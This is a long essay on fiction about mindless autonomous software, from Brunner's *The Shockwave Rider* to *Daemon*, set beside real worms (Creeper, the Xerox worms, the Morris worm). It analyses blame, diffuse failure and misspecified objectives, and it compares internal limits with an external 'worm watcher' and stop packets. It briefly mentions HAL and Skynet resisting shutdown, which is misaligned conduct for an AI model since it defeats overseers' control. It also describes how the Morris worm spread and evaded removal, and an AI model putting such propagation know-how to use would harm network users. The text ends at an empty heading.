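# Fiction of mindless autonomous software, from The Shockwave Rider to Daemon and The Fear Index

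## Software without a mind, villains and authors

Mindless autonomous software is a recurring subject of science fiction and thrillers. These programs act on the world and adapt to it without consciousness or understanding, and they are less familiar than fiction's thinking machines. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), converses with the astronauts, keeps secrets from them and pleads with the last of them as he shuts it down. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware and turns on the people who try to switch it off. The plots explain what HAL and Skynet want, whereas any motive behind a mindless program's actions must lie outside the program.

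John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) takes place in an early twenty-first-century America that depends on one data network. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, has run away from a government school for gifted children. He fights his pursuers with what Brunner calls tapeworms, programs that spread through the network and carry out instructions.

Daniel Suarez published *Daemon* in 2006 under his name spelled backwards, and finished the story in *Freedom™* (2010). In *Daemon*, a game designer, Matthew Sobol, has died and left behind a program that scans the internet for his obituary. The obituary sets off a series of other programs that, according to the novel's summary on Microsoft's website, move money, recruit people and kill.

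Robert Harris's *The Fear Index* (2011) takes place over about a day at a hedge fund in Geneva. The day is 6 May 2010, when American share prices actually collapsed and recovered within minutes. The fund's founder, a physicist, has built a trading program called VIXAL-4 based on his theories about fear. VIXAL-4's bets grow larger than his staff think safe.

### Worms, daemons, narrow AI and objectives

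In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, defined a worm as a program that runs on its own and passes a full working copy of itself to other machines. An example is a program that emails itself to every name in an address book, then does the same from each computer it reaches. A virus, by Spafford's definition, cannot run alone. It adds itself to another program and runs when someone starts that program. The novelists of the 1970s did not distinguish between the two words, and some specialists have doubted that the distinction matters much. In a newsgroup post, *Viruses DO belong here!* (1992), the security researcher Steven Bellovin considered worms and viruses essentially the same thing in different habitats.

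A daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts when a set event occurs. Spafford describes a mail daemon that waits for another computer to connect, then records the sender, the recipient and the message. The capitalized Daemon is Suarez's fictional system. A character in his *Freedom™* traces the word to the guardian spirits of Greek mythology, in a passage that the literary scholar Christian Giguère uses as the epigraph to *A New Hegemonic Hope* (2013).

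Narrow AI is software that does particular tasks well but has no general understanding. A car's route planner, for example, can find the quickest way across a city without understanding what a city is, and it can do nothing else. The book blogger Mal Warwick describes *Daemon* as a novel about "homicidal narrow AI". An objective is the quantity or goal that someone builds a program to pursue. The route planner's objective is to minimize travel time. If the quickest route passes a primary school as children are leaving, the planner will still choose it, because the objective doesn't account for their safety.

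### Goals without a mind

These novels separate three things that people confuse in ordinary speech: consciousness, understanding and goal-directed behaviour. Consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a burn. Understanding is a grasp of what a word or situation means, good enough to use in circumstances nobody prepared for. Goal-directed behaviour is action that keeps producing the same result as conditions change. An observer can establish that a system is goal-directed by disturbing it and watching whether it corrects itself, but this test doesn't show whether the system has experiences or understands anything.

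A thermostat has an objective, though nobody supposes that it feels the cold or knows what a room is. A householder sets the dial to 20 degrees, a sensor measures the air, and a switch runs the boiler for as long as the reading is below the setting. If someone puts a hot lamp under the sensor, the reading climbs to 25, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold, though no part has broken. The householder wanted a warm room, but the device's objective was always the sensor reading, which matched the room's temperature only until the lamp was put there.

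Unlike the thermostat, a spam filter adapts. Users mark some messages as junk, and the filter counts how often each word appears in junk and in ordinary mail. Suppose "lottery" appears in 40 of every 1,000 junk messages and in 1 of every 1,000 others. Finding that word in a message then multiplies the odds that it is junk by 40. If half of all mail is junk, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 40 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. A simple filter adjusts the odds in the same way for each other telling word and moves the message to the junk folder if the final odds pass a threshold. When spammers start to misspell "lottery", users mark the new messages, the counts change and the filter begins to catch the misspellings. In a sense it has learned something, but it has no notion of what a lottery is and will also junk a letter from a real lottery fund to a charity that has won a grant.

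So a program can pursue something, adjust to resistance and do damage with no mind at all. Readers easily forget this when the program is large. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, the interviewer introduces the Daemon as "a superbrilliant artificial intelligence". Hayden Millsley, in a summary on P2P Foundation's page *Daemon*, calls it relatively simple. Millsley's description fits the mechanism better. A reader's review, *Daemon & Freedom™*, points out that the Daemon never shows a hint of self-awareness and consists only of separate, individually plausible programs that scan newsfeeds for keywords and trigger events when the conditions are right. Frank Rieger, who interviewed Suarez, still found the accuracy of the whole implausible. His complaint about the plot is fair, but it concerns the brilliance of Sobol, who foresaw the events and chose the keywords.

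### Before 1975

Brunner was not the first to write about such programs. 3OHA's *Malware in 1970s science fiction* (2022) counts at least five stories from that decade that feature viruses or worms. The physicist Gregory Benford wrote "The Scarred Man" in 1969, and the magazine *Venture* printed it in May 1970. Its self-copying program is called VIRUS. Mullins pointed out in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* (2019) that this was two years before the earliest use of the word in this sense in the Oxford English Dictionary. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the research firm BBN, wrote Creeper, a real program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The dictionary's 1972 citation is David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One*, which grew out of magazine stories that began to appear in 1969, according to the dates in Novotny's *When Harlie Was One*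 (2019). Its main character is a thinking machine in the tradition of HAL, and according to SFWA's page *When Harlie Was One*, it has to fight against being shut down. The novel's mindless program, also called VIRUS, comes up only in conversation. The date of that passage is slightly uncertain, though Benford's story is earlier in any case. Tim May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, remembered reading that Gerrold and his publisher cut the passage from the first printing and restored it after Brunner's book had made the subject popular. May had not checked this and warned that his memory might be faulty, and Bellovin, who copied the passage out, said he was using the original version.

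### Three questions to put to every case

These early cases already differ in ways that "runaway program" hides. Three questions bring the differences out:

1. Does the program have a mind?
2. Does it carry out someone's intention?
3. Does it depart from that intention, and who then gets the blame?

If the answer to the second question is yes, the story has an intending author, a person whose purpose the program carries out. A reader can therefore treat the program's acts as that person's. A departure is the point where the program does something its maker did not want or foresee.

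Benford's VIRUS has no mind. It dials seven-digit telephone numbers at random, hangs up if a person answers, and copies its instructions to any computer of the same make that it reaches. Each computer then steals a few seconds at a time from its users and charges them to whatever account is running. One of the two men behind it calculates that it will reach half their employer's computers in North America in five months. They resign, set up as consultants and sell the cure, a program named VACCINE. Programmers notice that their jobs are running slow, but because the slowdown is random, they blame a fault in the machines. When the company discovers the scheme, it sends killers. Throughout the story, the program does only what the two men planned.

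Creeper had no mind either, and it had an author with a purpose. Thomas was developing software that let a running job move to a less busy computer, and Creeper was written to demonstrate that a program could move this way, according to Ray Tomlinson, who worked on it with him (OSnews, *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, 2014). Tomlinson changed it so that it sometimes copied itself. It could have visited 28 machines at most, the operators had agreed to the software that carried it, and by his account it caused no unintended problems, so there was nothing to blame anyone for. But Tomlinson saw that such a program could depart from its author's purpose if it failed to register that it had already visited a set of data and kept copying itself from site to site forever. He wrote a second program, Reaper, to find the copies and end them.

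In Gerrold's novel, the program departs from its design. VIRUS is supposed to copy itself to a new computer and erase itself from the old one, so that only one copy exists at a time. A bad telephone line garbles a transmission and produces copies that lack the order to erase. Every computer that receives one then keeps it and goes on dialling. Nobody intended this. According to Spafford's summary of the subplot, the inventor had meant to sell a remedy, but the mutation made it useless. Although the software does this harm by accident, Gerrold still made its inventor a crook, whom Spafford describes as an unethical scientist.

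Benford's recollections in *The Scarred Man Returns* suggest how a villain enters this kind of story. In the late 1960s he was programming at a laboratory in Livermore, California. "Bad code" was a constant nuisance there because researchers passed around programs with faulty pieces in them, perhaps by accident, and the pieces upset other people's work. It struck him that someone could do this on purpose. He wrote a few lines that attached themselves to outgoing programs, found them in a lot of unrelated code by the next day, and sent round a message telling people which lines to remove. When he came to write the story, he asked whether someone could make money from the trick. The story needed a plot, so he added two swindlers, who had no counterpart in the original nuisance.

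This is why a story can pass the first question and fail the second. Taking the mind out of the machine removes one possible villain, and a novelist who wants a motive will be tempted to make the programmer the villain instead. The combination is logical, since a will carries out a dead person's wishes without having any of its own, and a tripwire can be a murder weapon. *Daemon* follows this pattern. Giguère observes that the Daemon "has no subjective presence", and in the same essay he calls its maker a mastermind. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Suarez, Daniel* attributes the program's violence to the long-meditated revenge of the man who wrote it, rather than to a technical cause. The blurb on Risingshadow's page for *Daemon* also describes daemons as mostly benign and the people who design them as less reliably so.

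### The charge against villain stories

The charge against stories of this kind is that they teach people to expect an enemy behind a disaster and leave them unprepared for disasters that have none. If readers took nothing away from thrillers, it would matter little where a thriller places its villain.

Villain framing presents a harm as the work of someone or something that wants it. Its opposite is diffuse failure, in which many ordinary actions or systems together cause a harm that no one intended. For example, ten thousand drivers might use a route planner on an evening of bad traffic, and it shows each of them a short cut. The short cuts fill up, an ambulance is stuck in a side street for twenty minutes, and the patient dies. The drivers wanted to get home, the programmers wanted to save them time, and the software worked as designed. A detective would find no culprit, and an official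 who waited for signs of malice before changing anything would still be waiting when the next patient died.

Whether the charge is true matters for AI safety, because a public that watches for a malevolent machine or programmer may miss a system that is optimizing for the wrong quantity. The charge combines three claims, any of which could be false. The first is that the books supply a villain when the machine has no mind. The second is that software does serious harm without anyone intending it. The third, and the hardest to establish, is that the novels people have read influence what they look for in a crisis. All three can be tested against the novels of Brunner, Suarez and Harris, real programs that escaped their makers' control, and novels that have no mastermind.

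## The tapeworms of The Shockwave Rider

In *El jinete de la onda del shock*, the Spanish edition of his novel, Brunner (1985) thanks Alvin Toffler for most of the setting. Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) described people breaking down because society was changing faster than they could adapt. Fletcher Vredenburgh's *Disasterville U.S.A*, in Black Gate, adds a second influence, a frightening conversation about computer viruses and military research with Gregory Benford, who wrote "The Scarred Man". The two influences are in some tension, since future shock is unplanned and a virus is written deliberately.

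### A country on one network

People in the novel move to a new job and a new city once or twice a year. This "plug-in" way of life works because a data-net covering North America holds everyone's records and any telephone can reach it. Three hundred million people can use the net, but some see far more of it than others. A company director can hide part of his income where nobody can trace it without special permission, while his employees can't find out whether he is about to sell the firm. Many people rely on tranquillizers, and some collapse from what they call overload.

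Haflinger ran away from a school called Tarnover. Mayer, in *Shockwave Rider*, reprints Brunner's description of Tarnover and similar places as secret centres "dedicated to exploiting genius". Other countries have them too. The world's governments signed a nuclear disarmament treaty in 1989 and now compete in a "brain race" instead. Haflinger left at 22, after he learned that experiments at Tarnover were producing deformed children, whom the staff disposed of when they had finished studying them.

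Haflinger took with him a stolen identity code beginning 4GH. The government apparently issues such codes to people it allows to live under false names, and nobody below the level of Congress may ask for a printout of the data behind one. The code lets him enter a complete new identity into the net from an ordinary telephone. He has been a priest, a gambler and a consultant in computer sabotage. When the book opens, agents have caught him, and an interrogator named Paul Freeman is making him relive his six years on the run. Readers learn about all but the last of the worms through this interrogation.

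### Fluckner's worm and the counter-worm

Shad Fluckner releases the first worm out of spite against Haflinger, who is calling himself the Reverend Lazarus and running a church in an inflated plastic dome near Toledo, Ohio. Fluckner visits the church one Sunday night, and Haflinger curses him. Fluckner's company treats disturbed children, and he has just led a girl of about ten to believe that she has stabbed her mother to death, which he regards as therapy. He promises to take revenge on Lazarus for the insult.

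Fluckner uses a client's telephone to call the anonymous-denunciation department of a power company where he used to work. He keys in the code for the church, then adds codes for fraudulent misuse of charitable donations, for a freeze on assets until a court has ruled, and for notifying every computer in the credit service. He is unlikely to be discovered, because he left the company two years ago and its staff turnover is so high that more than half a million people could have entered the false data.

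By morning the church has no electricity. The compressor has stopped, and 22 tons of plastic have collapsed onto the altar and the trailer where Haflinger sleeps. A recorded voice tells him that he has no telephone credit until he can show that he has won his case, but he knows of no case. He realizes that Fluckner has released a self-propagating worm, which moves from one network junction to the next whenever anyone keys in Lazarus's credit code. Killing such a worm can take days or weeks.

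Brunner modelled his tapeworms on the intestinal parasite, which has a head and a long chain of segments, each able to produce more worms. In the software version, each segment behind the head is a piece of code with its own effect on a database or other system. Haflinger guesses that the head of Fluckner's worm is a denunciation code "borrowed" from a large company. Other computers accept the accusation because it seems to come from that company, and the segments behind the head do the damage.

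An ordinary citizen would now be ruined, but Haflinger has his 4GH code. He keys it in, reports an error due to fraud and asks for the reference number of the lawsuit, which gets him a dial tone. Then he sends a second worm to hunt down the first. He expects this to take half an hour, since the net is busy on a Monday morning and so many worms and counter-worms are loose that the machines give them the lowest priority, except in medical emergencies. The lights come on thirty minutes later, as he expected.

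Both worms do exactly what their authors want. Fluckner's is a fast-spreading libel. It can wreck a man's life overnight only because the power company, the telephone company and the credit service all act on an accusation before anyone checks it.

### Two worms for Hearing Aid

Later Haflinger and Kate Lilleberg, a student who has seen through his latest identity, take refuge in the Californian town of Precipice. Survivors of an earthquake that destroyed the San Francisco Bay Area built the town, mostly from salvage. It is one of the places where the government pays people to do without the net and other expensive technology. Its few thousand inhabitants run a telephone service called Hearing Aid. Anyone in the country can dial ten nines and talk to a volunteer, who listens without interrupting or giving advice.

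The service began in the weeks after the earthquake. A woman called Sweetwater was working on a switchboard, telling callers to stop blocking the lines, when she noticed that many of them weren't looking for relatives and just needed to talk. Between 500 and 2,000 people now call every day. Nearly half fear that someone is using information they lack to get ahead of them. One caller wonders why the gloomy man in the next office has started to laugh, and whether he has borrowed money to buy shares because he knows the firm is about to be sold.

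The callers need to know that no one else is listening. When Haflinger was a priest, the police monitored his confessional line, and he had to warn people about it. At Precipice, a worm written by a local programmer keeps the authorities out. It will scramble traffic on the net if anyone attacks it. This deters the government only while officials consider the damage too great. Haflinger estimates that removing the worm would destroy 30 to 40 billion bits of data, or about four or five gigabytes. At his last employer he had seen huge quantities of data being copied for safekeeping, and he realizes that the purpose is to let officials remove the worm and then restore what was lost.

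So he writes a replacement without being asked. He tells Freeman that it can't be removed unless someone dismantles the whole net, and that no backup would justify doing that. He is very proud of it. He had never before used his talent for other people without expecting a reward, and he says that it taught him how an artist feels.

### The worm that ends official secrecy

Freeman comes to sympathize with his prisoner and gives him access to a computer. Haflinger uses it to escape with Kate, whom government agents have kidnapped to pressure him. The two spend months travelling around the country with help from academics who have ties to Precipice. According to EBSCO's *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner*, Haflinger has decided that only a crisis big enough to disrupt everyone's settled life will make people act. He causes one with his last and largest worm.

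This worm makes the government's secrets available to anyone on the net, including the genetic experiments, the bribes that corporations have paid and the crimes that senior officials have concealed. The people most hurt by a crime receive the details automatically. In the society that is to follow, the worm can also trace illegal income, freeze criminals' accounts and direct credit to people in need, so the net takes over much of the work of a treasury and a court.

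*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), a paper on the authors' own experiments at Xerox, reprints two passages from the novel that explain how the worm survives. If the worm has six segments, A to F, spread over many computers, and an engineer erases D, a counterpart of D is still stored at another station. The worm divides and sends out a duplicate head, which collects the spare and puts it back. To get rid of D, the engineer would have to erase every copy at once, including those in parts of the net that he doesn't know about. A subordinate tells a Mr Sullivan that nobody can kill the worm without demolishing the net, and that it has passed a billion bits and is still growing.

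In Brunner's novel, a phage is a kind of worm that wipes what it takes in, though readers have used the word for several of these programs. Lawie's 2000 review, also titled *The Shockwave Rider*, instead distinguishes worms, which read and transform data, from phages, which are more dangerous and might shut down the whole network. Haflinger uses a phage to erase every trace of Lazarus when he decides to become someone else. He proposes a "replicating phage" for Hearing Aid, and he knows of another phage at Electric Skillet, a secret weapons centre, that could shut down the net in about thirty seconds to keep it from an invading army. The subordinate calls the worm that ends official secrecy "the exact inverse of a phage", because it adds to itself whatever it takes in.

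### What Haflinger doesn't know

While explaining this last worm, Haflinger admits, "By now I don't know exactly what there is in the worm." He says it is adding to itself automatically as it reaches places he never dared guess existed. Brunner doesn't develop this into a story about a creation that escapes its maker.

Haflinger has lost track of the worm's contents, but it still does what he built it to do. He needed a program that would go where he couldn't, since he couldn't list secrets he had never seen. He could not have foreseen every place it would reach, but he planned for it to gather and release what it found there.

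That answer depends on a distinction between contents and behaviour that doesn't hold in real computers. Data and instructions are both bits, and the segments of a Brunner worm are pieces of code. If Haflinger's worm absorbed one of the many other worms on the net and the new segment ran, his worm might start doing something he had never ordered, and he would have no way of knowing. In Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One*, noise on a telephone line is enough to change what VIRUS does. Haflinger's worm takes in much more foreign material than that, yet its behaviour doesn't change in this way.

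Brunner did consider one way such a program could run wild, by growing until it clogged the net. Haflinger says, almost in passing, that the worm's built-in limits will prevent this, but the only assurance that they work is his own. Ray Tomlinson had the same worry about Creeper and wrote a second program to deal with it.

### Where Brunner puts the villain

Much of the harm in the early chapters has no villain. One of Lazarus's parishioners, an electronics engineer, signed a six-month contract to work in orbit and learned too late that weightlessness was weakening her bones. When she had to give up the job, her guild immediately classed her as a contract-breaker. She can't challenge this without a lawyer, and she can't earn the money for one unless the guild lets her work. Nobody involved seems to wish her harm. In a lighter scene, a hotel runs out of champagne because a computer at the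 chain's headquarters has reserved the stock for resorts that can charge twice as much, and the manager can only apologize. These diffuse failures resemble Toffler's picture of a society changing faster than its people can adapt.

Brunner then introduces culprits, including a government that has become an oligarchy with roots in organized crime. After the earthquake, scientists connected with Precipice wrote *Disasterville U.S.A.*, a series of studies that has since been suppressed. According to Black Gate's summary, the studies raise the possibility that certain forces are orchestrating the country's decline. The decline at first looked like the accidental result of too much change, but by the end it is largely the work of people who profit from it, and a hero can expose them.

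The government's last act leaves no doubt that it is the villain. It sends an aircraft from a nearby base to drop a nuclear weapon on Precipice, despite the disarmament treaty. Someone warns the town through Hearing Aid. Despite the worm's power, the town survives only because Haflinger breaks into the military computers and forges a counter-order, which stops the plane just before it arrives.

Haflinger's worm has no mind and does exactly what he intended. Brunner makes Haflinger the hero and places the blame on the people whose secrets the worm publishes.

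Reviewers in 1975 had doubts about those people. Spider Robinson, writing in *Galaxy*, admired the message and thought some sections brilliant, but he said the book limped as a story and that many of the characters, including the main antagonists, were "cut from cardboard". Gerald Jonas, in the *New York Times Book Review*, was harsher, finding Brunner's choices about social detail so arbitrary that the whole structure collapsed. Jonas's objection seems too sweeping for a book whose credit freezes and data leaks are easy to recognize now, but Robinson's bears directly on the book's politics. Because the officials are so thinly drawn, the book never shows a decent one with a good reason to keep a secret. Haflinger has wondered whether his 4GH code belongs in theory to an undercover FBI agent. A worm that opened every official file would expose that agent along with the officials who take bribes.

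The clearest case of harm from a well-meant rule comes from Hearing Aid's call policy, not from a worm. Local gangs, perhaps with the government's encouragement, raid Precipice and burn down the house where Haflinger and Kate are living. Someone had called Hearing Aid to warn the town, but Kate cut the call off, as the policy required. The rule served callers well on other nights, but it hadn't been written with a raid in mind. Haflinger, close to collapse and wanting someone to blame, hits Kate, then leaves the town in remorse.

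### A good author and no way to stop the program

The last worm arguably should be impossible to kill. The government would remove any worm it could, as it was about to do with the first one at Hearing Aid, and because it controls the net, it could wait out a temporary leak. A worm with an off switch could not end official secrecy for good, because the officials with the most to hide would look for the switch.

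The book closes with a national vote by computer on two propositions. The first would abolish poverty, and the second would stop anyone from gaining an illicit advantage from what people know collectively. Brunner doesn't announce the result, but asks the reader, "how did you vote?" Although Haflinger has seized control of the country's infrastructure, the worm's economic programme will take full effect only if the voters approve it.

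The vote doesn't remove the difficulty. It takes place after the secrets are out, and nobody can make them secret again. The votes also pass through the net that the worm has spread through. If the country votes yes and regrets it ten years later, it can't repeal the worm as it could a law. The voters would have to give up the net, and with it their money, telephones and medical records.

In the case of Brunner's first worm, Fluckner put a false accusation of fraud into the net, and the net treated Lazarus, an innocent man, as a criminal. Haflinger's worm is supposed to find criminals in the net's data and freeze their accounts, but it is unclear how it would tell a real fraud from one that Fluckner had invented. If it froze a million accounts and was right about 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand innocent people would wake up as Lazarus did, in the dark and without a telephone. They would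 not have the stolen code that he used to override the order. The worm would harm them even while doing what its well-meaning author intended.

Haflinger is also a worrying person to trust with an irreversible act. He has collapsed from overload, hit the woman he loves and crippled a man in front of a television audience. He reproaches himself for his temper from the first chapters. Brunner makes these faults plain, yet has Haflinger create the final worm with only a few advisers and release it before the public has had a chance to discuss it.

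Lawie approves of Brunner's solutions, which he describes as putting the tools into the hands of the most capable people and so making those tools the means to a humane society. His description is accurate, but it leaves open who picks the most capable. A reader commenting under the review complained that Brunner kept retelling the story of the Messiah, with a collapsing society and one exceptional man who can put it right. Stephen Goldman drew the same contrast in the subtitle of his 1978 *Science Fiction Studies* essay, "John Brunner's Dystopias: Heroic Man in Unheroic Society". Black Gate calls the ending "impossibly happy", rushed and a little unclear.

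Brunner recognizes the danger of such programs. The phage at Electric Skillet, which could shut down a continent's communications in half a minute, is frightening because soldiers control it, and Fluckner's worm is frightening because any former employee with a grudge could have sent it. The final program uses much the same technique and is harder to stop, but it is not frightening, because Haflinger wrote it. Suarez's *Freedom™* later turns a threatening program into the basis of a new society in a similar way.

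### How the word "worm" caught on

Creeper came before Brunner's novel, so he didn't invent the worm, but he did supply its name. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates this sense of "worm" to 1975. Lexicographers gathering citations for the Oxford English Dictionary wrote in *Full record for worm n* that they suspected Brunner's was the first use, and they asked only for earlier examples. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, traces *worm* from Brunner's "tapeworm" through the Xerox laboratory in Palo Alto where Shoch and Hupp worked.

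The modern meaning of "worm" is closer to Fluckner's program than to Haflinger's. The Historical Dictionary defines a worm as a program designed to sabotage a computer or a network. The Computer History Museum credits Brunner with predicting "destructive worms", which fairly describes the one that brought down the church. Miller (2026), in the admiring essay *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (20)*, defines Brunner's worm as a "rogue" program inimical to a computer system. But no worm in the novel goes rogue. Each does what the person who released it intended, and the most powerful one helps the side that Brunner wants to win.

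## Two real worms that did what their authors never intended

Two early worms on real networks did things their creators would have wanted to prevent, which Haflinger's worm never does. At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, an experimental worm left running overnight crashed about a hundred computers. In 1988 a graduate student's worm overloaded machines across the United States.

### How the Xerox worms worked

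Shoch and Hupp had more than 100 Altos, early personal computers, on one local network. Cox (2008) explains in *Worms and Distributed Computations* that an Alto could run only one program at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home. At night most of the machines did nothing except test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them together on jobs that needed many computers.

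Brunner's novel gave the researchers a name for their programs more than an idea. They thank S. Weyer for pointing out the novel's relevance when they first tried such programs, and Cox thinks the underlying ideas probably predate the book. Lawrence Stewart remembers that Brunner later visited the centre and discussed how he had anticipated this side of networking (Stewart (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*).

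A Xerox worm consisted of several copies of a program, called segments, each on its own computer. Every segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. If the worm was short of machines, it grew in four steps:

1. A segment sent a query to one machine after another, working upwards from its own number on the network.
2. A machine that was only testing its memory replied that it was idle.
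3. The segment sent that machine a request to restart and to load its next program from the segment.
4. The machine loaded a copy of the worm, which could then search for another machine.

The segments regularly sent one another reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the rest removed it from their lists and one of them looked for a replacement. A user who wanted an Alto back restarted it, and the worm moved to another machine.

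Shoch and Hupp depended on their colleagues' goodwill and took care to keep it. No worm could take over an Alto that was running something else. They also omitted the code for writing to a disk, because someone might have left one in the drive and writing on it would be "a profoundly antisocial act". One of their worms displayed a cartoon on screens around the building for people arriving in the morning. Another kept a shared list of wake-up calls and telephoned users.

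### The crashed Altos

One night they left a small worm running on a few machines, with no task except to keep itself going. In the morning they found that dozens of Altos had crashed. If someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the machine counted as idle again, so the worm loaded its program there and the machine crashed again.

Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. They never confirmed this, but it would explain what they saw. Each new segment would have crashed before it could report, leaving the worm incomplete and still searching for another machine. The rule for replacing lost segments was working, but it made no allowance for a replacement that couldn't run.

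They couldn't tell which machines still held live segments, and some of the computers were in locked rooms. Fortunately, they had worried about something like this beforehand and had a separate control program that could send a packet, a short message on the network, ordering every worm to stop. They sent it and the worms stopped, but the packet couldn't revive the crashed machines, and their colleagues found 100 dead Altos around the building.

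### How a cut cable made two worms out of one

Shoch and Hupp identified another way a worm could grow when it shouldn't, even if no copy was corrupted. Suppose a worm has two segments, A and B, on computers at opposite ends of a cable, with a repeater in the middle to pass the signal on.

1. Someone disconnects the repeater. Both segments keep running, but their reports no longer reach each other.
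2. After a while A removes B from its list as dead, and B removes A.
3. A finds an idle machine at its own end of the cable and copies itself there. B does the same at the other end.
4. Someone reconnects the repeater. There are now two complete worms on four computers, although the experimenters had asked for one worm on two.

Neither segment has malfunctioned. A broken cable and a crashed computer look the same from A's end, and the rule treats both as the loss of a segment. A link that carried messages in only one direction could cause similar trouble, because one segment would count the worm as complete while the other tried to add a new segment.

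Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and added checks. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive reports would now shut down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also built a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that grew past set limits. After the test period, the worms ran without a fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

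Haflinger relies on limits inside his worm to keep it from clogging the net. The worm watcher was safer because it was a separate program. A corrupted copy of a worm might lose its internal limits, but it couldn't remove the ones the watcher enforced.

In Brunner's novel, the ability to replace lost segments only makes Haflinger's worm harder to kill. At Xerox, the same ability caused the trouble. The worm first replaced lost segments with a copy that crashed one machine after another. Then, when a connection broke, it replaced the segments it could no longer reach, which created a second worm.

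### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University in the autumn of 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities, laboratories and military sites. On 2 November, Morris released a worm onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that the worm came from Cornell.

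The worm entered computers through errors in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and exploited settings that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. Some sites told Spafford that it had quickly broken more than half of their passwords.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit describes the worm's design. Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it was supposed to use little of each computer's time. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris had the worm check whether a computer already held a copy and move on if it did. But a programmer could protect a machine by making it falsely report that it had a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

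Morris badly underestimated how often a machine would get the query. According to Spafford's chronology, a computer in the University of Chicago physics department logged more than 225 attempted infections between midnight and 7.30 a.m. If every seventh attempt had left a copy, that machine would have had 32 copies by the end of that period. He had expected shutdowns to clear out old copies, but a typical computer was shut down only once every week or two.

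Spafford, who had read the decompiled code, describes the rule differently. He says one worm in seven became "immortal" and never checked for others. The rest did check, and when two met, one of them was marked at random to quit, but it spent some time guessing passwords first. The check could also fail on a busy machine, leaving both copies running, and the extra copies made the machine busier and further failures more likely. Spafford's version is probably the better guide to the code, but in both accounts the one-in-seven exception was a large part of the problem.

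At the University of Utah, the average number of processes waiting to run on one machine rose to 100, when fewer than ten was normal. Princeton's main computer crashed when its average reached 68. At Purdue, the machines were so overloaded that Spafford couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. Like the programmers in Benford's story, he blamed the hardware, and he asked for a restart.

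Morris soon saw that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. Shoch and Hupp could stop their worms with one packet, but Morris had built in no way to stop his. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 in the morning with three brief instructions for stopping the worm. The worm had overloaded the network, which delayed the message for well over 24 hours.

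Doug McIlroy, a character witness at Morris's trial, recalled that Morris also confessed to his father, a computer security expert, once he realized "the folly of loosing an exponential" (McIlroy (2019)). An exponential process multiplies by the same factor in each generation. Even a population of worms that grew by a tenth each time would be nearly 14,000 times as big after a hundred generations.

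Morris's mistake resembles the one at Xerox. He added the exception to stop people from killing the worm, but it caused the worm to flood the machines.

### How many computers it reached

The Morris worm is most often said to have infected 6,000 computers. The General Accounting Office, which then audited government programmes for Congress, wrote that it had "reportedly" infected "up to 6,000" (*Computer Security*, 1989). Spafford first estimated less than 5 per cent of the internet, or fewer than 3,000 machines, but in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003) he cited estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. Seeley said only "hundreds or thousands" in *A Tour of the Worm* (1989). The figure of 6,000 looks like a guess at a percentage, since it is exactly a tenth of 60,000, roughly the number of computers then on the internet. It seems safe to say only that the worm infected thousands.

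The cost is no clearer. The Second Circuit put it at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each installation. Early estimates of the total ran as high as $100 million, which Ross calls "richly inflated" in the 1990 essay *Hacking Away at the Counterculture*. Reynolds (1989) reports in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* that most computers were free of the worm within two or three days. GAO found that the worm had apparently done no permanent damage, but warned that a few changes to the program could have caused a great deal.

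### What Morris wanted

The Second Circuit wrote that Morris aimed to show that security on computer networks was weak. Spafford called the motive a mystery and thought it odd that so many people inferred from the program's behavior that it was a harmless experiment.

The worm's code leaves Morris's intentions unclear. It contained nothing to destroy data, though Morris was skilled enough to add that easily, which suggests he didn't want to do direct damage. But the worm hid itself, had no way to be stopped and needed a complicated command to start it, so Spafford doubted that Morris had released it by accident or had meant it to stay small. It could transfer up to 20 files but used only three, so some people suspected he had planned a more ambitious version.

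By 2003, Morris had still not explained himself in public, but Spafford thought Morris's conduct tended to suggest he had meant no harm, because he had not tried to make money from his notoriety and had gone into networking research.

Cornell's investigators, whom Ross quotes, found a "juvenile act" without "malicious intent". They compared it to driving a golf cart through most of the houses in a neighbourhood on a rainy day. The driver may not break any china, but he should have known that his tyres would leave mud on the carpets. The comparison is good because it separates the driver's deliberate entry into the houses from his carelessness about the mud.

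Some people called for Morris to go to prison. Others thought he deserved a reward, and that the software vendors and the owners of the affected machines should be punished for being sloppy about security. Spafford likened this to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal. He was right that many sites lacked the staff or money to install every fix, but an arsonist intends the fire, and nobody had shown that Morris intended the crashes.

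GAO found that vendors were sometimes slow to repair known errors, sites neglected to install repairs, and no organization was responsible for security across the internet. These weaknesses, which one student could not have created, help explain why a mistake in one program disrupted so many places, but they don't excuse Morris for releasing it.

### *United States v. Morris*

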